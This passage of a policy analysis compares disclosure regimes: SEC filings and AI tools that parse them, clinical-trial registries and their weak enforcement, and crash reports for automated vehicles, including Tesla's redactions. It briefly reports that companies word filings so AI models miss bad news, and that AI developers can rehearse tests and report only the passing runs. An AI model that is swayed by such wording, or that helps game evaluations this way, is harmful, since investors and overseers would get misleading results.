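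Reading filings is worth more to large investors because they can apply what they learn to more money. The median hedge fund in Crane and colleagues' study managed $615 million. If reading filings really raises annual returns by 0.94 percentage points, it earns such a fund about $5.8 million a year, enough to employ several analysts. The same improvement would earn someone with $20,000 in shares $188 a year, which is little for the time it takes to study annual reports. Small investors therefore have good reason not to read filings, even when they are easy to obtain.

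Free access could even widen the gap, because skilled investors can do more with the same filings. Gomez tested this on 3,272 companies between 1991 and 1998. Nobody can observe what each investor knows, so Gomez inferred the gap from trading around earnings announcements. Well-informed investors learn little from an announcement and barely change their views, while poorly informed investors learn a lot. In theory, the more the two groups differ beforehand, the more trading accompanies a price change of a given size.

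After companies joined EDGAR, the link between trading volume and price changes was about 11% stronger than its average over the whole period, which suggests that the gap between investors had widened. The change was larger for companies whose annual reports were hard to read, as one would expect if skill at interpretation was the cause. In the published version, *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure Dissemination on Information Asymmetry among Investors* (2024), Gomez finds that the change was also larger for companies followed by few analysts, and concludes that EDGAR "benefited some investors at the expense of others".

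Gao and Huang (2018), in *Informing the Market*, used the same timetable and found more encouraging results. Individual investors' trades became better at predicting later share returns, mainly among people with internet access. Both studies could be right, since small investors may have learned something from EDGAR while professionals learned more. Gomez measured differences in knowledge, not how much money small investors lost because of them.

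### Gains for people who never read a filing

Someone with a workplace pension may own shares in hundreds of companies without ever reading a filing. That person still benefits if other people read the filings and this makes trading cheaper, prices more accurate or managers more honest.

There is reasonable evidence that trading became cheaper after companies joined EDGAR. Gomez found that the difference between the prices at which investors could buy and sell a company's shares fell by 4.7%, and a measure of how far each trade moved the price fell by 6.2%. Both measures usually rise when some traders know much more than others, including when managers know more than outsiders. Gomez infers that EDGAR narrowed the information gap between managers and investors by more than it widened the information gap among investors.

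Prices also seem to have become more accurate. *Do Information Acquisition Costs Matter?* (Kim 2022) studied 126 patterns in which accounting information had predicted unusually high or low share returns. EDGAR reduced the average profit from exploiting them by 4.0 percentage points a year, a fall of more than half. Such profits normally exist because share prices fail to reflect something in the accounts. As these profits shrink, people who buy shares without reading anything are less likely to pay the wrong price.

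Some of the gains went to companies. Goldstein, Yang and Zuo (2020) found in *The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies* that after EDGAR was introduced, companies could raise capital more cheaply, sold more shares to investors and invested more. But investors did less of their own research, and managers learned less from their companies' share prices, which contained less outside information than before.

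The evidence that EDGAR deterred fraud is indirect. Gomez found that senior executives made less money from trading their own companies' shares, and cites other work finding that sudden share-price crashes became less likely because investors could monitor companies better. Papers that Crane and colleagues cite also found visits by the US tax authority and bank regulators in the logs, so officials who can punish misconduct do read filings. These findings fit deterrence, but none of the studies counted frauds before and after EDGAR.

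Investors who don't read company filings depend on those who do to keep prices accurate. If prices reflected everything in the filings, nobody would profit from reading them and investors would stop. Hedge funds' profits are therefore partly a reward for keeping prices accurate, paid by the people who trade against them. A saver who holds a broad fund for decades benefits from accurate prices at little cost, while an amateur who trades often is more likely to lose money to better-informed investors.

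### Whether AI narrows the gap

If understanding filings is the main barrier, cheap AI should help ordinary investors. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes the most encouraging evidence, a study by Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou. They had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of 19 years of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, and checked whether investors traded in line with the ratings. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, professional short sellers traded in line with them, but retail investors (individuals investing their own money) did not. Afterwards retail investors did too, though the effect almost disappeared during ChatGPT outages.

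The outages make a coincidence unlikely. A seminar abstract from Renmin Business School, *AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality* (2025), adds that the ratings predicted share returns, so retail investors were probably acting on useful information. But the study did not measure whether they ended up richer.

Other studies suggest that those who were already ahead gain more. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year more than those that didn't. Small and young hedge funds saw no significant gain, and neither did other types of investment company. Funds that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out did best. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors and found that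 47% used generative AI for investing. Those with more financial education used it for harder tasks, such as comparing companies, and with a wider range of documents.

The professionals' advantage may shrink as their rivals catch up. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, a 2026 working paper that goes back to the early 2010s, found that AI hedge funds once outperformed other hedge funds but that their lead narrowed over time, even among early adopters.

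How accurately AI answers questions about a filing also depends on how people select the passages it is given. Du and Tang asked six models 432 numerical questions about filings. The models answered 47.2% correctly when a standard keyword search chose the passages, and 99.5% when they received exactly the right text.

Even a model that finds the right fact may not use it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, inserted a specific risk, such as a settlement payment, into the filings of twelve companies and varied the amount of unrelated text around it. In an extract of 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), the risk raised their main model's estimated probability of selling the shares by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens, the effect was indistinguishable from random variation, although even at 128,000 tokens the model still stated the fact correctly for all twelve companies when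 asked.

The largest freely downloadable model in the experiment did better, with an effect of 3.4 points at full length. Placing a structured summary of the key facts just before the request for a decision raised the main model's response to 8.5 points. An investment firm can build and test a procedure like that, but someone who uploads an annual report to a chatbot and gets an accurate quotation back has no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

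Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students practise this by reordering paragraphs without rewriting them, while other students try to undo the resulting bias. Companies also use AI tools to follow what their competitors disclose.

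The SEC is considering shorter filings, partly to avoid overwhelming investors and partly to reduce companies' costs. Shorter reports would help people who read the filings themselves, but would leave less for analysts and their software to find. Andrew Behar, who runs the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, told Bloomberg that the agency seemed to be suppressing information just when investors could finally handle more of it.

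## Registers of drug trials

The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where drug companies and universities describe their experiments on patients and later post the results. It is the closest precedent for a register of AI models and their test results. In both fields, the developer usually tests its own product and has a motive to publish only the good results.

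Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, recall that GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 for suppressing trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a newer class of painkillers raised the risk of heart disease. Doctors who relied on medical journals could not know that such results existed.

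### What sponsors must register and report

The sponsor of a trial, which is the company, university or agency responsible for it, names the treatment and the disease on the register, describes the design and states the primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked. Since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required sponsors to register a trial before the first patient enrols if they want to publish in its member journals. A US law of 2007 made registration compulsory for many trials and added a duty to post results, normally within a year of completion. Sponsors must report how many people took part, who they were, the results for each outcome and any harmful side effects.

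Trials have to be registered before they begin because a useless drug can appear to work by chance. Suppose such a drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes. The chance that it appears to work on at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can therefore usually announce a success. Making them name it beforehand reduces the chance of a false success to 5%. The same arithmetic applies to a company that runs 20 small trials and publishes the best one.

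The US law covers only trials that have some link to the United States and test a product the FDA regulates. It excludes phase 1 trials, the first small safety tests in people. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 overdue trials without posted results in October 2020, of which only four clearly fell under the law. The number covered was probably higher, because a court had just extended the law to older trials that the count left out.

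### What researchers gained

A register lets outsiders count the trials whose results are missing. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials linked to seven universities, all completed between 2014 and 2017. Five years after completion, 203 of them (19%) still had no results that the researchers could find on the register or in print. Anyone reviewing the evidence on one of those treatments at least knows that a trial took place and whom to ask about it.

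The study's figures imply that the register also supplied results for at least 102 trials that had no article, abstract or poster. Reviewers who pool every trial of a treatment to estimate its effect could include these results, which they would otherwise have had to leave out.

Researchers can also compare a published article with its register entry to see whether the authors switched the primary outcome. This check works only if investigators registered the trial before collecting the data. They had done so for only 64% of the Californian trials, and for the rest a reader cannot rule out that someone chose the outcome after seeing the results. Even advance registration doesn't prevent switching. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* cites investigators who found selective reporting among registered trials. Readers can detect a switch only if they compare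 the article with the entry.

### Late results and weak enforcement

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Sponsors had posted 41% of them on time and 64% at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and DeVito and colleagues thought a lack of enforcement was the likely reason.

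The FDA has the power to enforce the law but seldom uses it. It first sends a sponsor a "pre-notice" asking for the missing results. If the results are still missing, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. After another 30 days it can impose a fine, which can reach $10,000 a day according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices since 2013. In July 2026 the FDA's list contained eight formal notices, all since 2021, and no fines. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). An earlier FDA letter to Duchesnay concerned a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents.

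Campaigners have tried to make up for this with publicity. Oxford University's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a website that ranks sponsors by how much they report and shows the fines the government could have collected. In 2024 the FDA responded to a petition from a student-founded group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, by publishing its pre-notices, but it refused the group's request for fines, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes.

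In March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 sponsors about missing results from over 3,000 trials. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials probably covered by the law had no results, while an independent tracker put the figure at 21.5%. The campaign group TranspariMED blames such disagreements on the law's drafting, because officials have to search each trial's files to find out whether the law applies to it (*FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results*, 2026).

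Both estimates are lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found, but that is weak evidence of better behaviour, because results that were three months late in 2019 could have been reported in the years since.

The European figures look more impressive. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, recalls a spring 2026 study that found half of European drug trials were breaking a new transparency law. The agency promised action in July, expanded its reminders and began publishing compliance figures every quarter. Its latest figures show that under 10% of due results are missing. Such a large improvement in a few months is hard to believe, and the two counts probably measure different things, partly because the agency knows which sponsors have received extensions and outside researchers may not. Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED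 and welcomes the agency's efforts, adds that regulators do not seem to check whether the documents contain what the law requires, and some lack basic outcome data.

People also disagree about why results go unreported. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, blame most failures on missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. The Oxford data partly support them. The odds of reporting on time were almost 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for small sponsors, and three times as high for companies as for universities and similar institutions. This pattern would result from a shortage of administrative staff rather than from deliberate concealment. Still, companies with enough staff may withhold results for other reasons.

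### What competitors learned

In the spring of 2018 the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own drug, which blocked the same enzyme, and cited "the failure of a competitor's trial". Bristol-Myers ended three trials of a similar drug that it had acquired in a $1.25 billion takeover.

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured how common such reactions are. The study covers 10,637 projects that entered phase II between 1997 and 2014, each pairing one drug with one disease. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with projects of the same age and disease area whose developers had received no such news.

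| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies abandoned their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

Companies abandoned an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter, so the great majority continued even if that rate doubled. A rival's failure also leaves a larger market for other companies. Krieger found that this mattered only in markets with few competitors, where companies were less likely to give up after a rival's drug with a different mechanism failed.

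Two companies testing similar drugs might discover the same flaw around the same time. To check for this, Krieger repeated the analysis using only projects too young to have finished their first phase II trial and found similar effects. Companies whose drugs had already reached phase III, the last stage before approval, did not react to others' failures in phase II, presumably because they had better evidence of their own.

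ClinicalTrials.gov accounts for only part of this learning. It helped companies see which trials their rivals were running, but they usually heard about failures from press releases, company websites and financial filings. Krieger's data came from Cortellis, a commercial database that gathers all of these sources, and other services sell alerts about rivals' projects. As with freedom of information requests, some firms make a business of collecting public records for competitors.

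Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?* that companies were more likely to abandon a trial in progress when more rivals had disclosed results from closely related trials. Such companies were also less likely to disclose their own results, especially if they faced a lot of competition. An earlier version of the paper, which used 5,035 trials by US drug companies from 2007 to 2014, found that those that still disclosed were more often late.

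Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, reached a similar conclusion using differences in who sponsored trials. Companies in competitive markets disclosed fewer results, and Kao presents several kinds of evidence that they did so to stop rivals from learning. However, HEC Paris' *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation* reports that companies disclose more when they risk being undervalued.

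A drug company would like to read everyone else's results and keep its own private, and weak enforcement lets it do so. Companies that obey the law inform rivals who give them nothing in return, and obeying becomes less attractive as others disclose more. A credible fine would protect the companies that already comply, as well as the patients and researchers who need the data.

### Savings and losses

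Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have kept phase II projects running for another 1,683 quarters in total, 3.7% more than they did. At a conservative estimate of trial costs, this would have cost them over $2 billion. In Hirshleifer's terms, the information changed what companies produced, not just who profited. It probably also kept some patients out of trials of drugs with poor prospects.

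A company that discloses a failure may still lose by it, because its rivals learn for free what it paid to find out and can spend the savings on competing with it. Buyers may also offer less for a company once its past failures are visible, as the law firm McDermott points out in *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The lower price mostly moves money from the seller to the buyer, although seeing the failures also makes a bad purchase less likely. Consultants gain as well. Soon after the FDA's emails, Citeline's *The Regulatory Shift You Can't Ignore* (2026) advertised help with overdue results.

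Abandoning a project early saves money only if the drug would have failed anyway. Krieger's estimates imply 129 extra terminations, and about 16% of drugs that enter phase II are eventually approved. If the abandoned projects were typical of that phase, around 20 useful medicines were lost. The real number is probably lower, because a drug has worse prospects once a similar one has failed, but Krieger cannot tell how many of the terminations were wise.

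Krieger also warns about herding. Companies were more willing to take weak projects into phase II when many rivals were testing the same mechanism, perhaps because they expected to learn from the rivals' trials. Each company may be acting sensibly while the industry as a whole tries too few ideas. According to NEOMA, a French business school, research by Kyungran Lee and three colleagues found that compulsory disclosure of trial results improved companies' innovation strategies but did not always benefit patients.

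### The cost to small innovators

Breuer and colleagues found that innovation shifted towards larger companies when European rules made companies publish their accounts. Innovation declined mainly among smaller companies, particularly those in niche markets with few competitors, according to Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies*. The researchers found the same pattern after a German reform forced companies to obey a reporting duty many had ignored, so tougher enforcement seems to bring the drawbacks of disclosure as well as the benefits.

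In a column for VoxEU, the researchers explain that publication reduces the profit a company can expect from a new idea, which weakens its incentive to pursue one. This would hurt small companies more, because the accounts of a company with one product show rivals how profitable that product is, while a large company's accounts combine the figures for dozens of products.

A small drug developer is in a similar position, since publishing its only trial may reveal most of what makes the company valuable. It is also less likely than a large one to have staff who know the reporting rules. But the case for requiring publication is stronger for trial results than for company accounts, because patients can learn from the results whether a treatment is safe. Help with the paperwork, or a short delay before publication, would reduce the burden on small developers without allowing them to hide a failed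 trial.

### Applying the model to AI tests

An AI developer could register a test in the same way, by publicly naming the model, the test and the main measure before running it, then posting the result by a fixed date. Outsiders could then count the missing results, as the Oxford researchers do for drugs, even if a regulator did little. The FDA's difficulty in identifying overdue trials has made enforcement slower and more expensive, which suggests that an AI law should let anyone tell from the register entry whether a test is covered.

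Drug trials are much easier to define than tests of AI models. A trial follows a fixed protocol that sets the dose, the type of patient, the primary outcome and the end date. Phase II trials take a median of two and a half years, and Krieger cites average costs of between $13 million and $80 million. Sponsors need hospitals, volunteers and ethical approval, so they can hardly run a trial in secret and register it only once they know the result.

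An AI developer can often run a test before registering it. Many tests take only hours, so the developer can repeat them with different instructions, tools or numbers of attempts, then register the version that the model is sure to pass. This would defeat the purpose of registration, and selective reporting is already a concern with AI tests. The model may also change between the test and release, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same. Medical journals could insist on registration because researchers wanted to publish in them, but AI developers can publish results on their own websites.

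Registration would work best for tests that the developer cannot rehearse. An outside evaluator could register a plan, keep the questions secret and run the test once on the final version of a model before release. Registering the thousands of informal tests that developers run while building a model would prove very little, because nobody outside the company could tell how many earlier attempts the developer had left out.

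## Crash reports from automated vehicles

The United States has a working example of a mandatory incident database for AI systems. It covers crashes of cars that drive or partly drive themselves, and dates from June 2021, when the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). Unlike a drug trial, a crash isn't planned and can't be registered in advance, so the database depends on companies reporting crashes afterwards.

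The order covers both driver assistance and automated driving. A driver-assistance system (Level 2) can steer and control the car's speed at the same time, but the driver must stay alert throughout. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's taxis use one, and so does the Robotaxi service that Tesla has been testing in Austin, Texas. A prototype of such a system counts as automated driving even if an employee sits in the car to supervise it.

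### What companies must report

More than 80 companies have to report, including carmakers, taxi operators and suppliers such as the chip maker Nvidia. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. It also applies if the driver tried and failed to turn the system on during that time. The deadline is counted from when the company first learns of the crash, whether from the car, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't checked the facts.

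| What happened | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing, but none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 only | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Smaller damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

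Companies that file late, incomplete or untruthful reports can be fined up to $27,874 a day per violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single report filed 30 days late could cost a company up to $836,220.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. Earlier versions gave companies only one day to report the most serious crashes and covered driver-assistance crashes in which the only consequence was a tow. In *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley recalls speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order. Instead, the agency eased it from June 2025 but kept its basic structure. The current version lasts three years, and NHTSA has since asked for permission to keep collecting the reports. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, from a consumer group,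 supports the request.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. It decided in advance that companies could claim confidentiality for only three items on the form:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the car was within its "operational design domain", meaning the roads and conditions for which the company designed the system
- the narrative, a written account of what happened.

A company that wants to hide part of a narrative must bracket the specific words. NHTSA treats everything else on the form as public, because police forces and existing crash databases already make most of that kind of information available.

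### Tesla's redactions

Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of these reports and the other two items in almost all of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

For most of a year, Tesla redacted crash details from its automated-driving reports, while every other operator of automated vehicles, including Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, published detailed accounts of its crashes. In 2026 Tesla refiled its old reports without the redactions, and the news site Electrek summarized each crash in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

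The crashes took place between July 2025 and March 2026, and two caused injuries. In seven crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was stationary or moving forward slowly. In eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a kerb or a parked tow truck. Of the other two, one involved a dog and one involved a car reversing the wrong way in a car park.

Electrek had often criticised Tesla, but it concluded that the automated system was not to blame for most of the crashes. That seems fair, although it relies on Tesla's own descriptions. Tesla had hidden these narratives, so the public saw only the number of crashes, which made its taxis look worse than they probably were.

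The narratives also showed that a remote human operator was driving in two of the eight collisions with stationary objects, which readers could not have learned from the count. In both cases, the automated system had got stuck and the employee in the car had asked for help. The operator then drove into a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other. Companies planning a similar service could learn from this, as could cities deciding whether to allow one.

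Tesla has continued to publish crash narratives for its automated cars, including one from September 2026 about a taxi that hit a pothole in Dallas. It has not done so for its driver-assistance systems, which account for far more crashes and nearly all of the deaths in dispute. In November 2026, reporters were still working from redacted records of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving crashes.

### The *Washington Post*'s lawsuit

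The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA in 2024 for the missing details of driver-assistance crashes, including software versions, narratives and exact locations. Tesla joined the case on the agency's side. It argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its system worked and to count the crashes linked to it, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. The Drive, a motoring site, quotes Tesla's warning of "financial and economic harm". The *Post* replied that software versions were not secret because any Tesla owner can look them up in the car.

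On 25 March 2026, a federal judge ruled for Tesla on the points that mattered most to the company. According to the summary in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), NHTSA could withhold Tesla's software versions and narratives, but had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information or Tesla's answers on whether its cars were within their design domain. The judge wanted to know more about the privacy of the people involved before deciding whether NHTSA could withhold exact crash locations, but thought their interest in secrecy was slight.

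The result follows from how US law defines confidential information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the main question has been whether the company itself normally keeps the information private, even if the rest of the industry publishes it. The judge also gave weight to NHTSA's practice of granting Tesla's requests for secrecy, because Tesla had come to rely on it. A company can therefore strengthen its claim to secrecy by always insisting on it, and a regulator that routinely agrees makes the information harder to release later.

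The agency must still show that disclosure would do harm. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that disclosing the versions and narratives would do harm, but not that disclosing the design domain would. In September 2026, Tesla's reports still had all three items redacted.

### Would disclosure help Tesla's rivals?

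Tesla's best-known statement about competition concerns a different set of documents, its answers to an audit of late crash reports. In November 2025, Tesla told NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) that disclosing these answers would give competitors "substantial competitive knowledge". The answers described how its cars transmit data and how its staff investigate incidents, which a rival might well want to copy. But Tesla used almost identical wording in another investigation, so it looks like standard text rather than an assessment of particular documents.

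For the crash reports, the argument is most plausible for software versions. A rival that knew the version involved in every crash might see that one type of accident had stopped after a certain update, and conclude that Tesla had solved the problem. Tesla would also reveal more than Ford or Honda because it files so many more reports, which weakens the other carmakers' openness as evidence against Tesla. But a safety researcher would need the same information to check whether an update had worked.

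The case for hiding whole narratives is much weaker. Waymo competes directly with Tesla's taxis and publishes its own crash narratives. A rival engineer would probably gain little from learning that a Tesla reversed into a wooden pole at 1 mph. If a narrative about driver assistance contained a technical secret, Tesla could redact only that sentence.

Some of the possible harm to Tesla would also benefit the public. If drivers learned that a system often missed stop signs, they might buy another car or watch the road more carefully. Tesla might lose sales, but that is one way disclosure is supposed to improve safety.

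Tesla has other reasons to prefer secrecy. Electrek reports that a Florida jury awarded $243 million over a 2019 death involving Autopilot, and that Tesla faces lawsuits worth up to $14.5 billion over its driver-assistance systems. Detailed narratives could help plaintiffs find similar crashes. Tesla also warned NHTSA in a letter that "nefarious actors" might use its information to smear the brand. Its concern about competitors may be sincere, but a regulator should ask for evidence before accepting it, because secrecy also serves these other interests.

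### Late reports

In 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's compliance with the order. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that September, lists 123 reports that Tesla may have filed late, some on crashes from many months earlier. The agency asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash and why the report had taken so long. It also asked about crashes that customers had described in complaints or warranty claims but that Tesla might never have reported.

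The deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash, so a late report is not always a violation. NHTSA had early indications that faulty communication equipment in some cars had delayed the information. Tesla had listed the source of some reports as an "Internal Data Process Review", which could mean that it had held the data for some time before anyone noticed. Tesla sent its first answers in November and asked the agency to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", so the public cannot easily judge which explanation is right.

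A long delay makes a report less useful to everyone, because evidence disappears and other drivers keep using a system that may have a fault. The FDA has a similar power to fine sponsors who withhold trial results, but it has to search for the missing results. NHTSA could find late reports for its audit by comparing two dates on the same form, but it has no such simple check for crashes that a company never reports.

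### Who uses the reports

NHTSA is the best-documented user of the reports, which it receives unredacted. Ann Carlson, the agency's former acting head, who signed the original order, told MPR News (2025) that the reports had given it "an important window into what is happening on the road".

In 2025 NHTSA began to examine whether Full Self-Driving runs red lights, drives on the wrong side of the road or uses the wrong lane at junctions. By early December the agency had gathered 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 reports under the order, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Reports under the order made up 18% of these 80 leads, and complaints made up most of the rest. Any driver can complain about a traffic violation, including the many that do not end in a crash and so never trigger a report.

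The reports are more useful for identifying which crashes deserve a closer look. In December 2025, NHTSA requested further data on 22 reported Tesla crashes, and in March 2026 it requested data on another eight. Tesla claimed confidentiality for its answers both times.

An earlier investigation into Tesla crashes shows how much more NHTSA can learn from a car's own logs. The agency examined what drivers did in 135 crashes and found that in 82% they braked less than a second before impact or not at all. It could also estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. In more than half of these, it had been visible for at least five seconds, so an attentive driver would often have had time to react. Nobody could work this out from the public reports, even with the narratives restored, because the reports do not include second-by-second data.

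This depends on NHTSA having staff to read the reports. Engadget notes that government cuts in early 2025 removed about 10% of the agency's workforce, including around half of the small team responsible for automated vehicles.

Manufacturers may also learn from having to report crashes. On 27 June 2024, Tesla reported a fatal crash from the previous November. NHTSA found that Tesla began work the next day on an update to the software that detects when its cameras cannot see well. The timing suggests that preparing the report drew Tesla's attention to the problem. If so, the report benefited future drivers who had not read it. But Tesla may have only just learned of the crash, in which case it might have started the update anyway.

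Journalists use the fields that Tesla cannot redact. For each report of a fatal crash, Lambert, who edits Electrek, looks for a local news story about an accident in the same city and month. He converts the time on the report to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that the car model and outcome match. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026), Lambert connected one report with the death of Stephen Field, aged 82, in Buena Vista, New Jersey. *Tesla's record month* (2026) identified four fatal crashes in July 2026 that the public had not previously linked to driver assistance. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches from the investigation.

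This work is possible only because NHTSA decided in advance that the city, the time and the car model were not confidential. If it had let companies argue over every field, Tesla might have redacted those too. But a match proves only that the system was on, or that the driver had recently used it or tried to, not that the system caused the crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas using driver assistance were stationary in live traffic lanes. The system may have stopped the cars, or the drivers may have. The crash narratives might show which, but Tesla has redacted them.

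Commercial firms have begun to repackage the reports, much as resellers do with FDA inspection records. The Machine Record, a website, turns reports under the order into case pages, such as *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, which covers the pothole accident in Dallas. The pages and a weekly email are free. The site sells alerts about particular companies and a dossier of everything it has on a single company. Since the original data are free, customers pay for convenience rather than access, so this business does less harm than one that depends on records staying hard to obtain.

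But repackaging can introduce mistakes. The Dallas page gives one report number in its text and a different one in its list of sources. A reader who wants to rely on the case would have to check NHTSA's files to find out which is correct.

Other users are harder to trace because anyone can download the data without asking. An insurer could look for vehicle models that crash in unusual ways before setting its prices. A rival could read Waymo's narratives to find situations in which to test its own cars. Both uses could prevent accidents as well as earn money. But the reports don't include the distance driven, which would be a problem for the insurer, as it is for researchers.

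### Crash counts without mileage

Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, the most for any month so far. Judging whether that is a lot requires exposure data, in this case the distance the cars covered with the system on. Over 500 million miles, 236 crashes would be one every 2.1 million miles, and over 250 million miles the rate would be twice as high. The order does not collect mileage, so people using the public database cannot tell whether a high count means that a system is more dangerous or just used more. Lambert makes the same point in Tesla's favour, since its customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's.

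Even if total mileage were known, comparisons between companies could mislead. Drivers may use one system mainly on motorways and another in city traffic, where minor collisions are more common. Companies also learn about crashes in different ways. If a car transmits data to its maker, the maker can detect a crash that nobody complains about, whereas a maker without such a connection may never learn of it or report it. NHTSA also says that some companies labelled driver-assistance systems as automated driving, and vice versa.

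An episode from before the order shows what can go wrong when mileage is missing. In January 2017 NHTSA announced that the rate of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. A sceptical researcher asked for the underlying data, but the agency refused and he had to sue to get them (Salon, 2019). Tesla argued then too that disclosure would expose its secrets, but the judge did not find this persuasive, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*. The judge ruled in 2018, before the Supreme Court made such claims easier to win.

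Quality Control Systems Corporation, the researcher's firm, repeated the calculation in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) and concluded that the claim was not well founded. Much of the mileage from before Autosteer was installed was missing, and how the agency handled the gaps had distorted the result.

Suppose a group of cars has 10 crashes in 10 million miles before an update, and crashes at the same rate afterwards. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing from the records, the earlier rate appears to be 1.67 crashes per million miles instead of 1. The update then seems to have cut crashes by 40%, although it had no effect. The regulator had Tesla's data when it made its claim, but it took an outsider with the same data to find the error.

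NHTSA can demand mileage data when it investigates a company. In the traffic-violation case, it told Tesla to report how many miles its customers had driven each month with Full Self-Driving on and with it off. But these requests cover one company at a time, and Tesla routinely asks the agency to keep its answers secret.

Companies can publish whatever comparisons suit them. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA about a Reuters investigation into Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human drivers. The senator called the analysis behind those claims weak and misleading, and said gaps in the agency's data made such problems possible.

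NHTSA could close the largest gap by adding one more monthly form for each company to report the miles driven with each system on motorways and on other roads. A monthly total reveals much less about how a system works than a crash narrative or a software version does. A company that advertises its safety record per mile would also struggle to argue that its mileage is a trade secret.

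## Public databases of AI incidents

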